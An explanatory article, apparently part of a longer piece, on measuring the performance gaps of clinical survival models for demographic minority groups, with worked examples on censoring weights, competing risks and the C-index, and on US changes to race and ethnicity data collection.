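# How Well Clinical Survival Models Work for Demographic Minorities, and How to Measure the Gaps

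## Risk models, incomplete follow-up and demographic groups

A clinical time-to-event model, or survival model, predicts when a patient will have an event such as a stroke, cancer, kidney failure or death, or how likely the event is by a given time. Doctors and health services act on these predictions. In many countries, doctors offer a statin once a patient's predicted ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke passes a threshold. Some screening programmes invite people with a high predicted cancer risk for a scan, and a kidney clinic with a long queue can prioritise the patients most likely to lose kidney function soon. A hospital short of resources may depend on a survival model to rank its patients by risk (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022, *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*), and the ranking then has to be fair as well as accurate.

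Developers usually report one figure for how well a risk model works across everyone in a test dataset. That figure can be good even if the model does badly for a small group. In an invented example, a model gets the risk seriously wrong for 10 in every 100 patients in the majority and 30 in every 100 in a group that makes up 5% of the population. The overall error rate is 11 in 100, close to the majority's rate, although the smaller group's rate is three times as high. Some patients in that group miss a drug or scan they need if the model understates their risk, or may take a drug for years with little benefit if it overstates their risk.

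A performance gap is the difference in one performance measure between two groups, or between one group and the whole population. In the example, the gap is 20 points when compared with the majority and 19 when compared with the whole population. Gaps are harder to measure in real records because the outcome is missing for many patients and the group label is missing or wrong for others.

### Event time, censoring time and horizon

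Most studies end, or lose touch with patients, before every patient has had the event. Someone who joined a stroke study six years ago and is still well has an unknown ten-year outcome. Others drop out of the record because they change insurer or move abroad. Statisticians call this censoring. Because observation stops before the event, the record gives only a lower bound on the event time. Survival analysis has had incomplete data from the start. John Graunt published what may be the first life table in London in 1662 without having anyone's age at death, and largely guessed the ages from the recorded causes, as Chen (2024) recounts in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*. Chen also warns against leaving censored patients out of the data, since they may have traits that make the event much less likely, and a model fitted without them would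 not learn this.

In the notation of Sonabend and colleagues, every patient has an event time $Y$ and a censoring time $C$. The record contains only the earlier of the two, $T=\min(Y,C)$, and an indicator $\Delta$, which is 1 if $T$ is the event time and 0 if it is the censoring time. For example, $(4,0)$ describes a patient who was event-free for four years and was then lost to follow-up. Death from an unrelated cause makes the event impossible rather than unobserved, so statisticians treat it as a competing risk rather than as censoring.

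Many models produce a survival function, $S(t)=P(Y>t)$, the probability of still being event-free at time $t$. It follows from the hazard, which is the rate at which events occur at time $t$ among people who have not had one yet:

$$h(t)=\lim_{dt\to 0}\frac{P(t\le Y<t+dt\mid Y\ge t)}{dt},\qquad S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

With a constant hazard of 0.02 per year, ten-year survival is $e^{-0.2}$, about 0.82, so the ten-year risk is about 18%. This is less than $10 \times 0.02 = 20\%$ because people who have had the event are no longer at risk of a first one.

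The horizon is the time to which a risk refers, ten years in that example, and the risk at horizon $\tau$ is $1-S(\tau)$. Ordinary classification tools need a yes-or-no outcome for each patient (did the patient have the event within ten years?), and that outcome is unknown for a patient who left the study after four years. Sonabend and colleagues add that a fairness check at one fixed date is sound only if the decision depends on exactly that date, which they say is generally not the case.

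### The Cox model and its alternatives

The best-known survival model is the one David Cox published in 1972:

$$h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p)$$

The $x$'s are the patient's characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and the $\beta$'s are weights that the fitting procedure estimates from data. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ is the same for all patients. At each event time, the fitting procedure compares the patient who had the event with everyone still under observation, so censored patients contribute to every comparison until they leave.

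The exponential factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at all times, which raises the baseline survival to the power of that factor. If the baseline ten-year survival is 0.90 and a patient's hazard is twice the baseline, that patient's survival is $0.90^2=0.81$ and the ten-year risk is 19%. Chen notes that this assumption of proportional hazards often fails in practice. The model also uses the same baseline and weights for every demographic group unless group membership is among the $x$'s.

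The alternatives include survival forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks. Chen cites a catalogue of more than 60 neural networks for survival analysis. Developers also pretrain large models on health records and then adapt them to a particular outcome. All of these produce a predicted risk or a ranking, so an auditor can compare their performance across groups in much the same way.

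### A cohort of eight patients

The eight patients below are invented, and small numbers keep the arithmetic visible. Times are in years from the day of the prediction.

| Patient | Group | Time | What ended observation | Predicted 10-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 2 | event | 0.60 |
| A2 | A | 5 | event | 0.40 |
| A3 | A | 8 | censored | 0.30 |
| A4 | A | 10 | censored | 0.10 |
| B1 | B | 3 | event | 0.20 |
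| B2 | B | 4 | censored | 0.15 |
| B3 | B | 6 | event | 0.35 |
| B4 | B | 10 | censored | 0.05 |

Each group has two events among four patients, so simple division gives a ten-year risk of 0.50 in both. Excluding A3 and B2, who left before year ten, leaves two events among three patients in each group, a risk of 0.67. Neither calculation properly uses the time A3 and B2 were observed.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, does use it. At each event time the analyst counts the patients still under observation just before, $n_i$, and the events at that moment, $d_i$. The estimated share still event-free is the product of the fractions that came through each event time:

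$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

| Group | Event at year | Under observation | Fraction that came through | Share still event-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| A | 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.375 |

No event follows in either group, so the estimated ten-year risk is $1-0.50=0.50$ in A and $1-0.375=0.625$ in B. The whole difference comes from when the censored patients left. A3 left at year eight, after the last event in group A, so the estimate did not change. B2 left at year four, before the second event in group B, so only two patients remained under observation at year six and one event halved the estimated survival probability.

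Reweighting the patients gives the same result. Each patient in B starts with a weight of one quarter. When B2 leaves, that quarter is split equally between B3 and B4, who now carry three eighths each. The risk is the total weight of the two patients who had events, $1/4+3/8=5/8$. B3 and B4 stand in for B2, which is valid only if B2's prospects were like theirs. If B2 moved away because of good health and a new job, 0.625 is probably too high. The true share of these four people with an event by year ten is either two quarters or three quarters, depending on what happened to B2, and we cannot tell which from the data alone. The same is true in group A for A3. Censoring weights extend this reweighting to other performance measures by counting an observed patient more when similar patients were likely to have left by then.

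The pooled estimate for all eight patients is 0.55, slightly below the mean of the two group estimates, 0.5625. The pooled calculation redistributes B2's weight to patients in both groups, so members of A partly stand in for a member of B.

A Kaplan–Meier estimate describes a group of people and does not predict the outcome of any individual. Here, an analyst can use it as the observed result to compare with the predictions in the last column of the first table.

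### What counts as a minority

In this field, a group is a set of patients who share a recorded demographic attribute such as race, ethnicity or sex. "Minority" usually means a racial or ethnic group that is small within the dataset, so the same group can be a minority in one hospital's records and the largest group in another's. A group's share of the dataset can also differ from its share of the national population. Black people, for example, are 13% of the US population but 33% of patients with end-stage kidney failure, according to American Kidney Fund figures in Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements*.

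Sometimes "minority" means only the smaller of two groups. In one benchmark dataset that researchers use to test fairness methods, women are the minority, at 45% of patients. A result from such a dataset is weak evidence about a group that makes up 3% of patients and may have only a handful of events. The choice between comparing a group with everyone else and comparing it with the whole population also matters more when the group is large. For a measure that averages over patients, the gap between a group and the whole population equals the gap between the group and everyone else, multiplied by everyone else's share of the population. If the gap with everyone else is 20 points, the gap with the whole population is 19 points for a group of 5% and 11 points for a group of 45%.

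Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, finds that the evidence on health care AI concentrates on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### How patients get their labels

The label may come from patients themselves or from an administrative record, and the two overlap. According to Talking Points Memo, when a patient in the United States reaches kidney failure, staff at the treatment facility typically interview the patient to complete a federal form. Until 2025, they asked about race and ethnicity and recorded the patient's answers. Elsewhere, a clerk may fill in the field at registration, or a hospital may copy it from an insurer's file. Researchers who receive the dataset often cannot tell which of these happened.

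Errors in the demographic label tend to make a gap look smaller. In the earlier example, predictions were bad for 30 in 100 of the minority and 10 in 100 of the majority. If a fifth of the people with the minority label really belong to the majority, the rate in the labelled group is $0.8\times30+0.2\times10=26$ in 100, and the gap against a correctly labelled majority falls from 20 points to 16. This assumes that the mislabelled patients are otherwise typical. If clerks mislabel mainly the patients who rarely come in, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

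People are recorded as "other" when they fit none of the few answers on a form, or more than one. Researchers add to this category when they merge groups too small to analyse separately. Its members may have nothing in common except that there are few people like them in the data, so a performance figure for "other" doesn't describe any actual community. The make-up of the category also differs between datasets.

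A patient's race or ethnicity can be recorded as "unknown" because the patient skipped the question, refused to answer or was never asked. It can also be missing because an insurer was instructed not to pass on the answer. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) removed race and ethnicity from the enrolment form for private Medicare plans from January 2026. Applicants in autumn 2025 could still answer the questions on the old form, but in its *January 2026 Enrollment Form Changes FAQ*, CMS instructed plans to start immediately submitting those responses as "form left blank" or "I choose not to answer". Analysts who read these entries as refusals will therefore be wrong about some applicants.

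Broad categories lose information even when every label is correct. Suppose that a category contains two communities of equal size, with true ten-year risks of 6% and 14%, and that a model predicts 10% for everyone in it. The model looks accurate for the category as a whole because mean predicted risk equals observed risk, but it overstates one community's risk by two thirds and understates the other's by more than a quarter. This is why some researchers report results for separate Asian ethnic groups instead of one "Asian" category. CMS adopted finer categories for its enrolment form in 2022 to give health plans more detailed information, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), which objects to their removal. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes repeated delays to the deadlines for agencies' plans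 under new federal standards for recording race and ethnicity.

### Medicare's removal of race and ethnicity questions

Nobody can measure a gap for a group that the records do not identify. Medicare officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms in July 2025, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026). CMS's own documents confirm this for one form, the CMS-2728, which a treatment facility completes for every patient who reaches kidney failure. The new version took effect on 16 July (CMS, 2025). The removed items include ethnicity, race, country or area of origin or ancestry, and a question on how patients describe themselves, according to CMS's *Reference Guide* (2025). Parham (2025), in *Non-Substantive Change Request*, had asked for the edits on CMS's behalf in May to align the form with two executive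 orders, one on gender and one on diversity programmes.

On 9 April 2025, the White House budget office approved removing the voluntary race and ethnicity questions from the enrolment form for Medicare Advantage and prescription drug plans (Nguyen, 2025, *Non-substantive Change Request*). The new form became standard on 1 January 2026. When a commenter asked for the questions to be restored, CMS cited the executive orders and a lighter burden on plans, and said that agencies need not seek public comment on "non-substantive" changes like this one.

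Medicare still collects both items in some settings. CMS's *Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Quality Reporting Program (IRF QRP) Overview of Data Elements* (2025) lists them on the admission assessment for rehabilitation hospitals in every quarter of 2026.

The kidney form matters most for survival research because it feeds the U.S. Renal Data System, the national registry of kidney failure. In their *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, the National Kidney Foundation, American Society of Nephrology and American Nephrology Nurses Association credit the form with the finding that Black Americans are nearly four times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. They asked CMS to restore the questions and have patients report their own race and ethnicity. Researchers can still audit a model by race on patients who started treatment before the change. For later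 patients, they need to get race from another record, which may contain errors.

Medicare rates dialysis centres on patient deaths with a formula that adjusts for race and ethnicity, among many other factors. It is not yet clear how CMS will calculate the ratings without those two variables. The Brown researchers simulated the effect of removing them by calculating ratings for 6,895 centres with and without the variables, using data from 2017 to 2020. Without them, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, while about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and with fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared. These changes came entirely from the formula, since care was the same in both calculations.

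KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026) examines a rule, proposed in September 2026, that would prohibit the same questions in the census. Census counts supply the denominators for death rates by group, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. About 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease in 2023, but calculating that the rate is 21% higher among Black Americans requires population counts. An auditor needs the same counts to judge whether a dataset under-represents a group.

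### Who asks for results by group

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for publishing studies of prediction models, authors should report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, including sociodemographic ones. The guideline has no legal force, and US federal requirements are shrinking. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to offer its users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's intended population, known risks and performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a final rule of October 2026 eliminates these "model cards". The rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

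A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools"; McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the ban's scope. A court struck out other parts of the rule in October 2025, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed in June that the rest stands. The rule does not specify a performance measure or require anyone to publish results by group. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses a separate 2026 rule in which HHS removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. A measured performance gap is evidence of unequal effects.

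## Follow-up that ends earlier in one group than in another

If follow-up ends sooner for one group's patients than for another's, an analyst sees fewer of that group's outcomes, and the recorded outcomes may not be typical of the group. This can make the model appear to perform differently across groups when it doesn't, or hide a real difference.

### Why some groups leave sooner

In the United States, patients often drop out of a dataset because they change insurer. *Enrollment in Dual-Eligible Special Needs Plans and Disenrollment Rates* (Meyers, Macneal and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.7 million people in private Medicare plans who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Within a year, 24.5% of Black members and 19.1% of White members had left their plan. Most of those who left joined another private plan. A national dataset could still follow them, but a dataset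 built from one insurer's claims would lose many of them.

Studies of kidney failure that rely on claims from traditional, government-run Medicare have a similar problem. About 102,000 of 372,000 patients with kidney failure switched to private plans in 2021 or 2022, according to *Medicare Advantage Enrollment Following the 21st Century Cures Act*. Its counts imply that 38% of Black patients switched, compared with 21% of everyone else.

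Minority patients do not always leave follow-up earlier than White patients. *Unwinding of Continuous Medicaid Coverage Among Pediatric Community Health Center Patients* estimates that 17.1% of American Indian or Alaska Native children lost Medicaid coverage, compared with 9.4% of White, 9.0% of Black and 5.9% of Asian children.

Patients also stop coming to the clinic. In *Patient Follow-up After Endovascular Treatment of Cerebral Aneurysms*, Sorrentino, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) followed 937 patients at one Florida hospital for up to five years. The hospital lost touch with non-White patients after 1.7 years on average and with White patients after 2.6 years. The differences by insurance (1.1 years without it, 2.9 with it) and language (0.8 years for patients who did not speak English, 2.6 for those who did) were larger. The researchers compared one characteristic at a time, so it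 is unclear from their figures how much of the racial difference comes from insurance and language. Patients who never returned lived 214 miles away on average, compared with 98 miles for those who completed five years. *Incidence and sociodemographic characteristics of coexisting function-limiting musculoskeletal problems and psychological distress* reports that non-European students at Swedish universities had 1.87 times the odds of dropping out of a study within three months, compared with Swedish-born students.

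Late enrolment shortens follow-up even if nobody leaves the study. A study might recruit from one district for twelve years and add a second district, with a different ethnic mix, for the last five. When the dataset closes, no one from the second district will have more than five years of follow-up.

Researchers can add to the imbalance by including only patients observed for a minimum period. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other filters on four databases. In three, the filters tended to remove a larger share of Black than White patients. Differences were small in the fourth, All of Us, a US research programme that recruits for diversity. A six-year minimum left only 18% of the patients at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre.

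### Dropping the leavers or counting them as event-free

Consider a large invented population in which events occur at a constant rate of 5% a year in both the majority and the minority. The true ten-year risk is therefore 39.3% in each. Majority patients leave the records at a rate of 2% a year and minority patients at 10%, for reasons unrelated to their health. The two simplest ways of handling the leavers give these results:

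| Ten-year risk | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Leavers counted as event-free | 36.0% | 25.9% |
| Leavers dropped | 42.0% | 53.7% |

Counting patients who leave early as event-free misses any events they have afterwards, and minority patients leave early more often. Dropping these patients causes the opposite error, because a patient who has an event in year one stays in the sample after only one year of follow-up, while a patient who stays well must be followed for all ten. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* that the remaining sample therefore has too many patients with early events.

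A model that predicts a 39.3% risk for everyone is correct on average in both groups. Yet its predicted-to-observed ratio in the minority would be 1.52 with the first shortcut and 0.73 with the second, so it would appear to greatly overstate the minority's risk in one analysis and understate it in the other. The shortcuts can also hide a gap. If the minority's true risk were 53.5%, counting leavers as event-free would give an observed risk of 36.0% in both groups, and the same model would appear equally accurate in each even though it understated the minority's risk by about 14 percentage points.

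Developers of yes-or-no classifiers also have to choose how to handle censored outcomes in their training data. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* cites two earlier studies in which classifiers that treated these outcomes as missing poorly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients.

### Deriving the censoring weights

Censoring weights correct for the missing outcomes by using the chance that an analyst would have seen them. Let $K(t)=P(C\ge t)$ be the probability that a patient's censoring time is $t$ or later. An event at time $Y$ appears in the records only if the patient has not left by then. If leaving is unrelated to the event time, the chance of this is $K(Y)$. When $K(6)=2/3$, for example, the records show two of every three events that happen at year six, so each visible one should count as 1.5. In general, the weight is $1/K$,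 and the chance of being seen cancels out:

$$E\left[\frac{\Delta\,\mathbf 1(T\le\tau)}{K(T)}\right]=E\left[\mathbf 1(Y\le\tau)\,\frac{P(C\ge Y\mid Y)}{K(Y)}\right]=P(Y\le\tau)$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The left side uses only recorded data, and the right side is the true risk at horizon $\tau$.

Analysts usually estimate $K$ with the Kaplan–Meier method, treating leaving as the event and no longer counting patients as at risk of leaving once they have the real event. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* then gives each patient who has the real event before the horizon a weight of $1/K$, with $K$ evaluated at the event time. Patients still event-free at the horizon get $1/K$ with $K$ evaluated at the horizon, and those who left before the horizon without an event get zero.

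In group B of the eight-patient cohort, three patients were under observation just before B2 left at year four, so $K$ falls from 1 to 2/3. B1's event at year three counts as 1, and B3's at year six as 1.5. The ten-year risk is $(1+1.5)/4=0.625$, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

If the analyst instead estimates $K$ from all eight patients, $K$ falls only to 5/6, because six people were under observation just before B2 left. Each event at years five and six then counts as 1.2 events. A4 and B4 reached year ten, so they count as event-free at the horizon.

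| Patient | Status at year 10 | Weight from own group | Weight from everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | event | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | event | 1 | 1.2 |
| A3 | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| A4 | event-free | 2 | 1.8 |
| B1 | event | 1 | 1 |
| B2 | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | event | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B4 | event-free | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With pooled weights, the risk is $(1+1.2)/4=0.55$ in both groups, and the difference of 12.5 points between A and B disappears.

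### Group-specific or pooled weights

The cohort is too small for us to tell which answer is right, but we can tell in the large population because we know its true risks. Suppose the minority is 5% of patients. By year ten, $K$ is 0.82 in the majority and 0.37 in the minority, but the pooled estimate is 0.80 because it mostly reflects the majority. A minority patient who has an event just before year ten should count as 2.7 patients but counts as about 1.3. With pooled weights, the estimated risk is 39.9% for the majority and 28.3% for the minority, which is not much better than counting patients who left as event-free. Weights estimated within each group give the correct risk of 39.3% in both.

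Weights must therefore depend on group when groups leave follow-up at different rates and the analyst wants a result for one group or a comparison between groups. The analyst can estimate a separate curve for each group or include group membership in a model of who leaves. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each group to weight pairs of patients when measuring ranking across groups. Prince and colleagues warn that using a single curve for everyone can also bias the weighted Brier score, a measure of prediction error.

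A small group, however, may have too few patients for a reliable curve of its own. *PRISM-AD quantifies clinical and genetic contributions to cognitive risk prediction*, which uses data from several studies, estimates a curve for each age band within each study but uses the whole study's curve for any band with fewer than 50 visits. If an auditor applied this rule to ethnic groups, the smallest ones would get pooled weights, with the error just described.

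Analysts also have to decide whether to estimate the curve from the training data or the test data. Prince and colleagues found that the choice usually matters little. They suggest that the test data may be better when the sample is small or when leaving follow-up depends on patients' characteristics. Both conditions are common when auditing a model for a minority group.

### When sicker patients leave

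Group-specific weights, like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assume that patients who leave follow-up have the same prospects as those who stay. Wang and colleagues formally state the assumption that, within each group, censoring is independent of both the event time and the predicted risk. Censoring is called informative when leaving carries information about the outcome. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond badly to a drug and move to another hospital. These patients are also the most likely to stop taking the drug, which is the event under study.

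Insurance records give reason to doubt the assumption. In the study by Meyers and colleagues, 28.6% of people with three or more hospital stays left their plan within a year, compared with 19.6% of people with none. The problem can also be worse in one group. *Disproportionately higher asthma risk and incidence with high fructose corn syrup* reports on a cohort of young US adults that lost 15.7% of its Black participants and 9.5% of its White participants. Among those lost, about 57% of the Black participants and 27% of the White participants drank beverages sweetened with the syrup every day, a habit the study links to asthma. The researchers think these losses may have led them to understate asthma risk among Black participants.

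If recorded characteristics explain who leaves, analysts can estimate $K(t\mid x)$, the chance that a patient with characteristics $x$ is still under observation at time $t$. They then need only assume that censoring is independent of event time among patients with the same $x$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, simulated a population in which patients at higher risk tended to leave sooner. With the heaviest censoring, the true risk at the last time point was 68%, but the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate averaged 55% even with 5,000 patients. The best weighted estimate was almost exactly right on average, but it used the true censoring probabilities, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

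How the analyst applies the weights also matters in a small group. With 100 patients in the same scenario, dividing the sum of the weighted events by the number of patients, as in the cohort above, had a typical error of 39 percentage points. It gave a risk above 100% in more than 8% of runs. Applying the weights at each event time, to both the events and the patients still under observation, reduced the typical error to 12 points.

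No weighting can correct for reasons that nobody recorded. The dermatology guide recommends checking what predicts leaving and whether the same things predict the event, but this covers only recorded characteristics. A sensitivity analysis goes further by asking how different the leavers would have to be to change the conclusion. In the large population, the analyst could assume that event rates after leaving are half, equal to or double those of patients who stay:

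| Event rate after leaving | Majority risk | Minority risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.8% | 33.2% | −4.6 |
| Equal | 39.3% | 39.3% | 0 |
| Double | 41.8% | 48.7% | +7.0 |

In all three cases, the records would look identical and group-specific weights would give 39.3% for both groups. Even when leaving means the same thing in both groups, the error is larger in the minority because more of its patients leave. An analyst who knows something about why patients leave can judge which row is most plausible and use a different multiplier for each group.

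The most cautious version assumes nothing about the patients who left. In the eight-patient cohort, each group's true risk is either 50% or 75%, so group B's risk could be 25 percentage points lower than group A's, the same, or 25 points higher.

### When too few patients remain

The weights also require that some patients in every group remain under observation up to the horizon, a condition called positivity. If $K$ is 0.05, one patient counts as twenty, and a single event can change the group's result greatly. If $K$ is zero, there is nobody to reweight. This is the case at ten years for the second district in the study that added it for the last five years, so weighting cannot estimate that district's ten-year risk.

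This is more likely to happen in a small group. *The referral-to-attendance gap in vestibular rehabilitation* describes 99 patients who attended treatment for dizziness at a South Florida clinic. Only 25 had scores from both before and after treatment, and none of the 13 non-White patients was among them. The study did not measure time to an event, but it has the same problem, because reweighting the White patients' scores cannot show how the non-White patients fared.

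For this reason, analysts stop at a truncation time $\tau$ while $K$ is still well above zero. Wang and colleagues require $K$ to stay above a positive minimum in each group they compare. A fair comparison needs the same $\tau$ for every group, so the group with the shortest follow-up sets the limit. An audit of a ten-year risk model may then be able to test only its five-year predictions.

Some analysts cap the weights instead. The PRISM-AD researchers set a cap of 10, which none of their weights reached. A cap makes results more stable but undercounts late outcomes, mainly in the group that loses the most patients.

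### Death from other causes

An analyst who treats death from cancer, a competing risk for stroke, as censoring assumes that the patient would otherwise have faced the same stroke risk as the survivors. The resulting estimate is the stroke risk patients would have if nobody died of anything else first.

The cumulative incidence function gives the probability of actually having the event by the horizon:

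$$F_1(\tau)=\int_0^\tau S(t)\,h_1(t)\,dt$$

Here $h_1(t)$ is the hazard of a stroke and $S(t)$ is the chance of having had neither a stroke nor a competing death by time $t$. Someone who has died no longer contributes to the stroke risk.

Suppose the stroke hazard is 2% a year in two groups, while the hazard of death from other causes is 1% a year in the first and 4% in the second. The usual method, which treats deaths as censoring, gives a ten-year stroke risk of 18.1% in both groups. The cumulative incidence is 17.3% in the first group and 15.0% in the second, so the usual method overstates risk by about 5% in the first group and 21% in the second.

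Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025) prove a general version of this in *Competing Risks*. Among patients who would have the event by the horizon if nothing else could happen first, the share who have a competing event first equals the overstatement as a fraction of the inflated risk. In the example, that share is 4.7% in the first group and 17.0% in the second. In their simulations, neural networks that treated competing events as censoring overstated risk much as less flexible models did. The proof depends on what would have happened to people who died, which no dataset can record.

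Censoring weights still work with competing risks if the analyst counts only departures from the study, not deaths, as censoring when estimating $K$. If B2 had died of an unrelated cause at year four instead of moving away, everyone's ten-year outcome in group B would be known, $K$ would stay at 1 until year ten, and the risk would be $2/4=0.50$, the same as in group A. Recording the death as censoring would again give 0.625 and suggest a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

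The group with higher mortality has a lower cumulative incidence of stroke partly because more of its members die before having one, so the lower figure doesn't mean they are healthier. If a clinic offers treatment based only on predicted stroke risk, correcting the estimate will move some of these patients below the treatment threshold. The corrected prediction is accurate, but the clinic still has to decide whether people who face several serious risks should get less preventive care.

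Evidence from real patients supports the theory only in part. Jeanselme and colleagues used data on 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running US study of heart disease. By the end of follow-up, 25.6% of those aged 50 or over had died without cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger people. Accounting for these deaths reduced prediction error most in the older group, as the theory predicts. But the improvement there was clear only at one year. At ten years it was a twentieth as large and smaller than the variation between test samples, although competing deaths should matter more over longer periods. The model that accounted for these deaths would have spared 1.8% of people unnecessary treatment, while a further 0.2% would have missed treatment they needed. The researchers compared people by age and sex but not by race.

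## Ranking patients within a group and across groups

A kidney clinic with forty appointments and two hundred referrals has to decide whom to see first. The exact risks the model predicts matter less for that decision than how it ranks the patients. The usual measure of how well a survival model ranks patients is the concordance index, or C-index, which Frank Harrell and colleagues introduced in 1982.

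### Counting pairs

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient who had the event first also had the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable if one patient had an observed event while the other was still event-free and under observation. Analysts usually count a pair with tied predictions as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

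The eight-patient cohort has 28 pairs, of which 20 are comparable. B2 left at year four, so nobody knows whether B2 had the event before A2, A3, A4, B3 or B4. Nobody knows whether A3 had the event before A4 or B4 either. A4 and B4 can't be compared with each other because both were event-free when the study ended.

| Patient with the earlier event | Comparable pairs | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|
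| A1 (year 2) | 7 | 7 |
| B1 (year 3) | 6 | 3 |
| A2 (year 5) | 4 | 4 |
| B3 (year 6) | 3 | 3 |

The C-index is $17/20=0.85$. All three errors involve B1, who had an event in year three with a predicted risk of 0.20, lower than those of A2, A3 and B3.

The calculation requires one ranking of all patients. A Cox model provides it, but other models can predict survival curves that cross, so that one patient has the lower predicted survival at two years and another at ten. For these models, Chen describes a version of the index that compares two patients' predicted survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event. In a proportional hazards model, the two versions give the same value.

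### Late events and the choice of horizon

Harrell's index leaves out every pair in which the shorter observed time is a censoring time. This biases the index even when patients leave the study for reasons unrelated to their health, according to *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models*. Late events are more likely to be missing from the records than early ones, so the index puts too much weight on how well the model ranks early events.

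Hajime Uno and colleagues corrected this in 2011 with censoring weights. A pair is comparable only if both patients are still under observation at the time of the earlier event. If $K(t)$ is the chance that one patient is, the chance for two is $K(t)^2$, and each pair therefore gets a weight of $1/K^2$. With $r$ for predicted risk, and with only events before a truncation time $\tau$ counted, the formula, which *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* gives without the truncation, is:

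$$C_\tau=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i\,\hat K(T_i)^{-2}\,\mathbf 1(T_i<T_j,\;T_i<\tau)\,\mathbf 1(r_i>r_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i\,\hat K(T_i)^{-2}\,\mathbf 1(T_i<T_j,\;T_i<\tau)}$$

In the cohort, the pooled $K$ falls to 5/6 when B2 leaves, so each pair whose earlier event came at year five or six counts as $(6/5)^2=1.44$ pairs. The model ranked all seven such pairs correctly, so the index rises from 0.85 to 0.87.

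The weighted index still depends on how long the study lasted. High-risk patients tend to have their events early, and those who remain are more alike and harder to rank. Concordance therefore tends to fall as follow-up gets longer, and a study that stops early gets a higher value than one that follows everyone to the event, as *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* explains. This is another reason to use the same truncation time for every group.

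A time-dependent AUC suits a clinic that acts on ten-year risk better than the C-index does. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. For the ten-year AUC, the analyst compares patients who had the event by year ten with those who were still event-free then, and weights each pair by $1/[K(T_i)K(\tau)]$. In the cohort, four patients had events and two reached year ten without one, and the model ranked all eight pairs correctly. The ten-year AUC is therefore 1, although the C-index is 0.85. The model ranked three pairs wrongly in the C-index because it gave B1 a low risk. The ten-year AUC leaves out all three, because two concern the order of events within the ten years and the third involves A3, whose ten-year outcome is unknown.

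Chen warns that the C-index is "improper" for risk at a fixed horizon, meaning a wrong model can score higher than a correct one. Suppose 18% of type P patients have the event, all in year one, and 20% of type Q patients have it, all in year nine. A correct ten-year model gives Q the higher risk. In pairs with one patient of each type, P has the event first in 18% of pairs and Q has it first in $0.20\times0.82=16.4\%$. The correct model scores $16.4/34.4=0.48$, and a model that reverses the two types scores 0.52. On the same pairs, the correct model has the higher ten-year AUC, at 0.53.

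### Splitting the index by group

Most audits compute the C-index separately for each group, using only pairs of patients from that group. This within-group concordance cannot detect a model that ranks everyone in one group too low, because shifting every score in a group by the same amount leaves the order within the group unchanged. It also leaves out many of the comparisons a clinic makes, since patients from all groups wait in the same queue.

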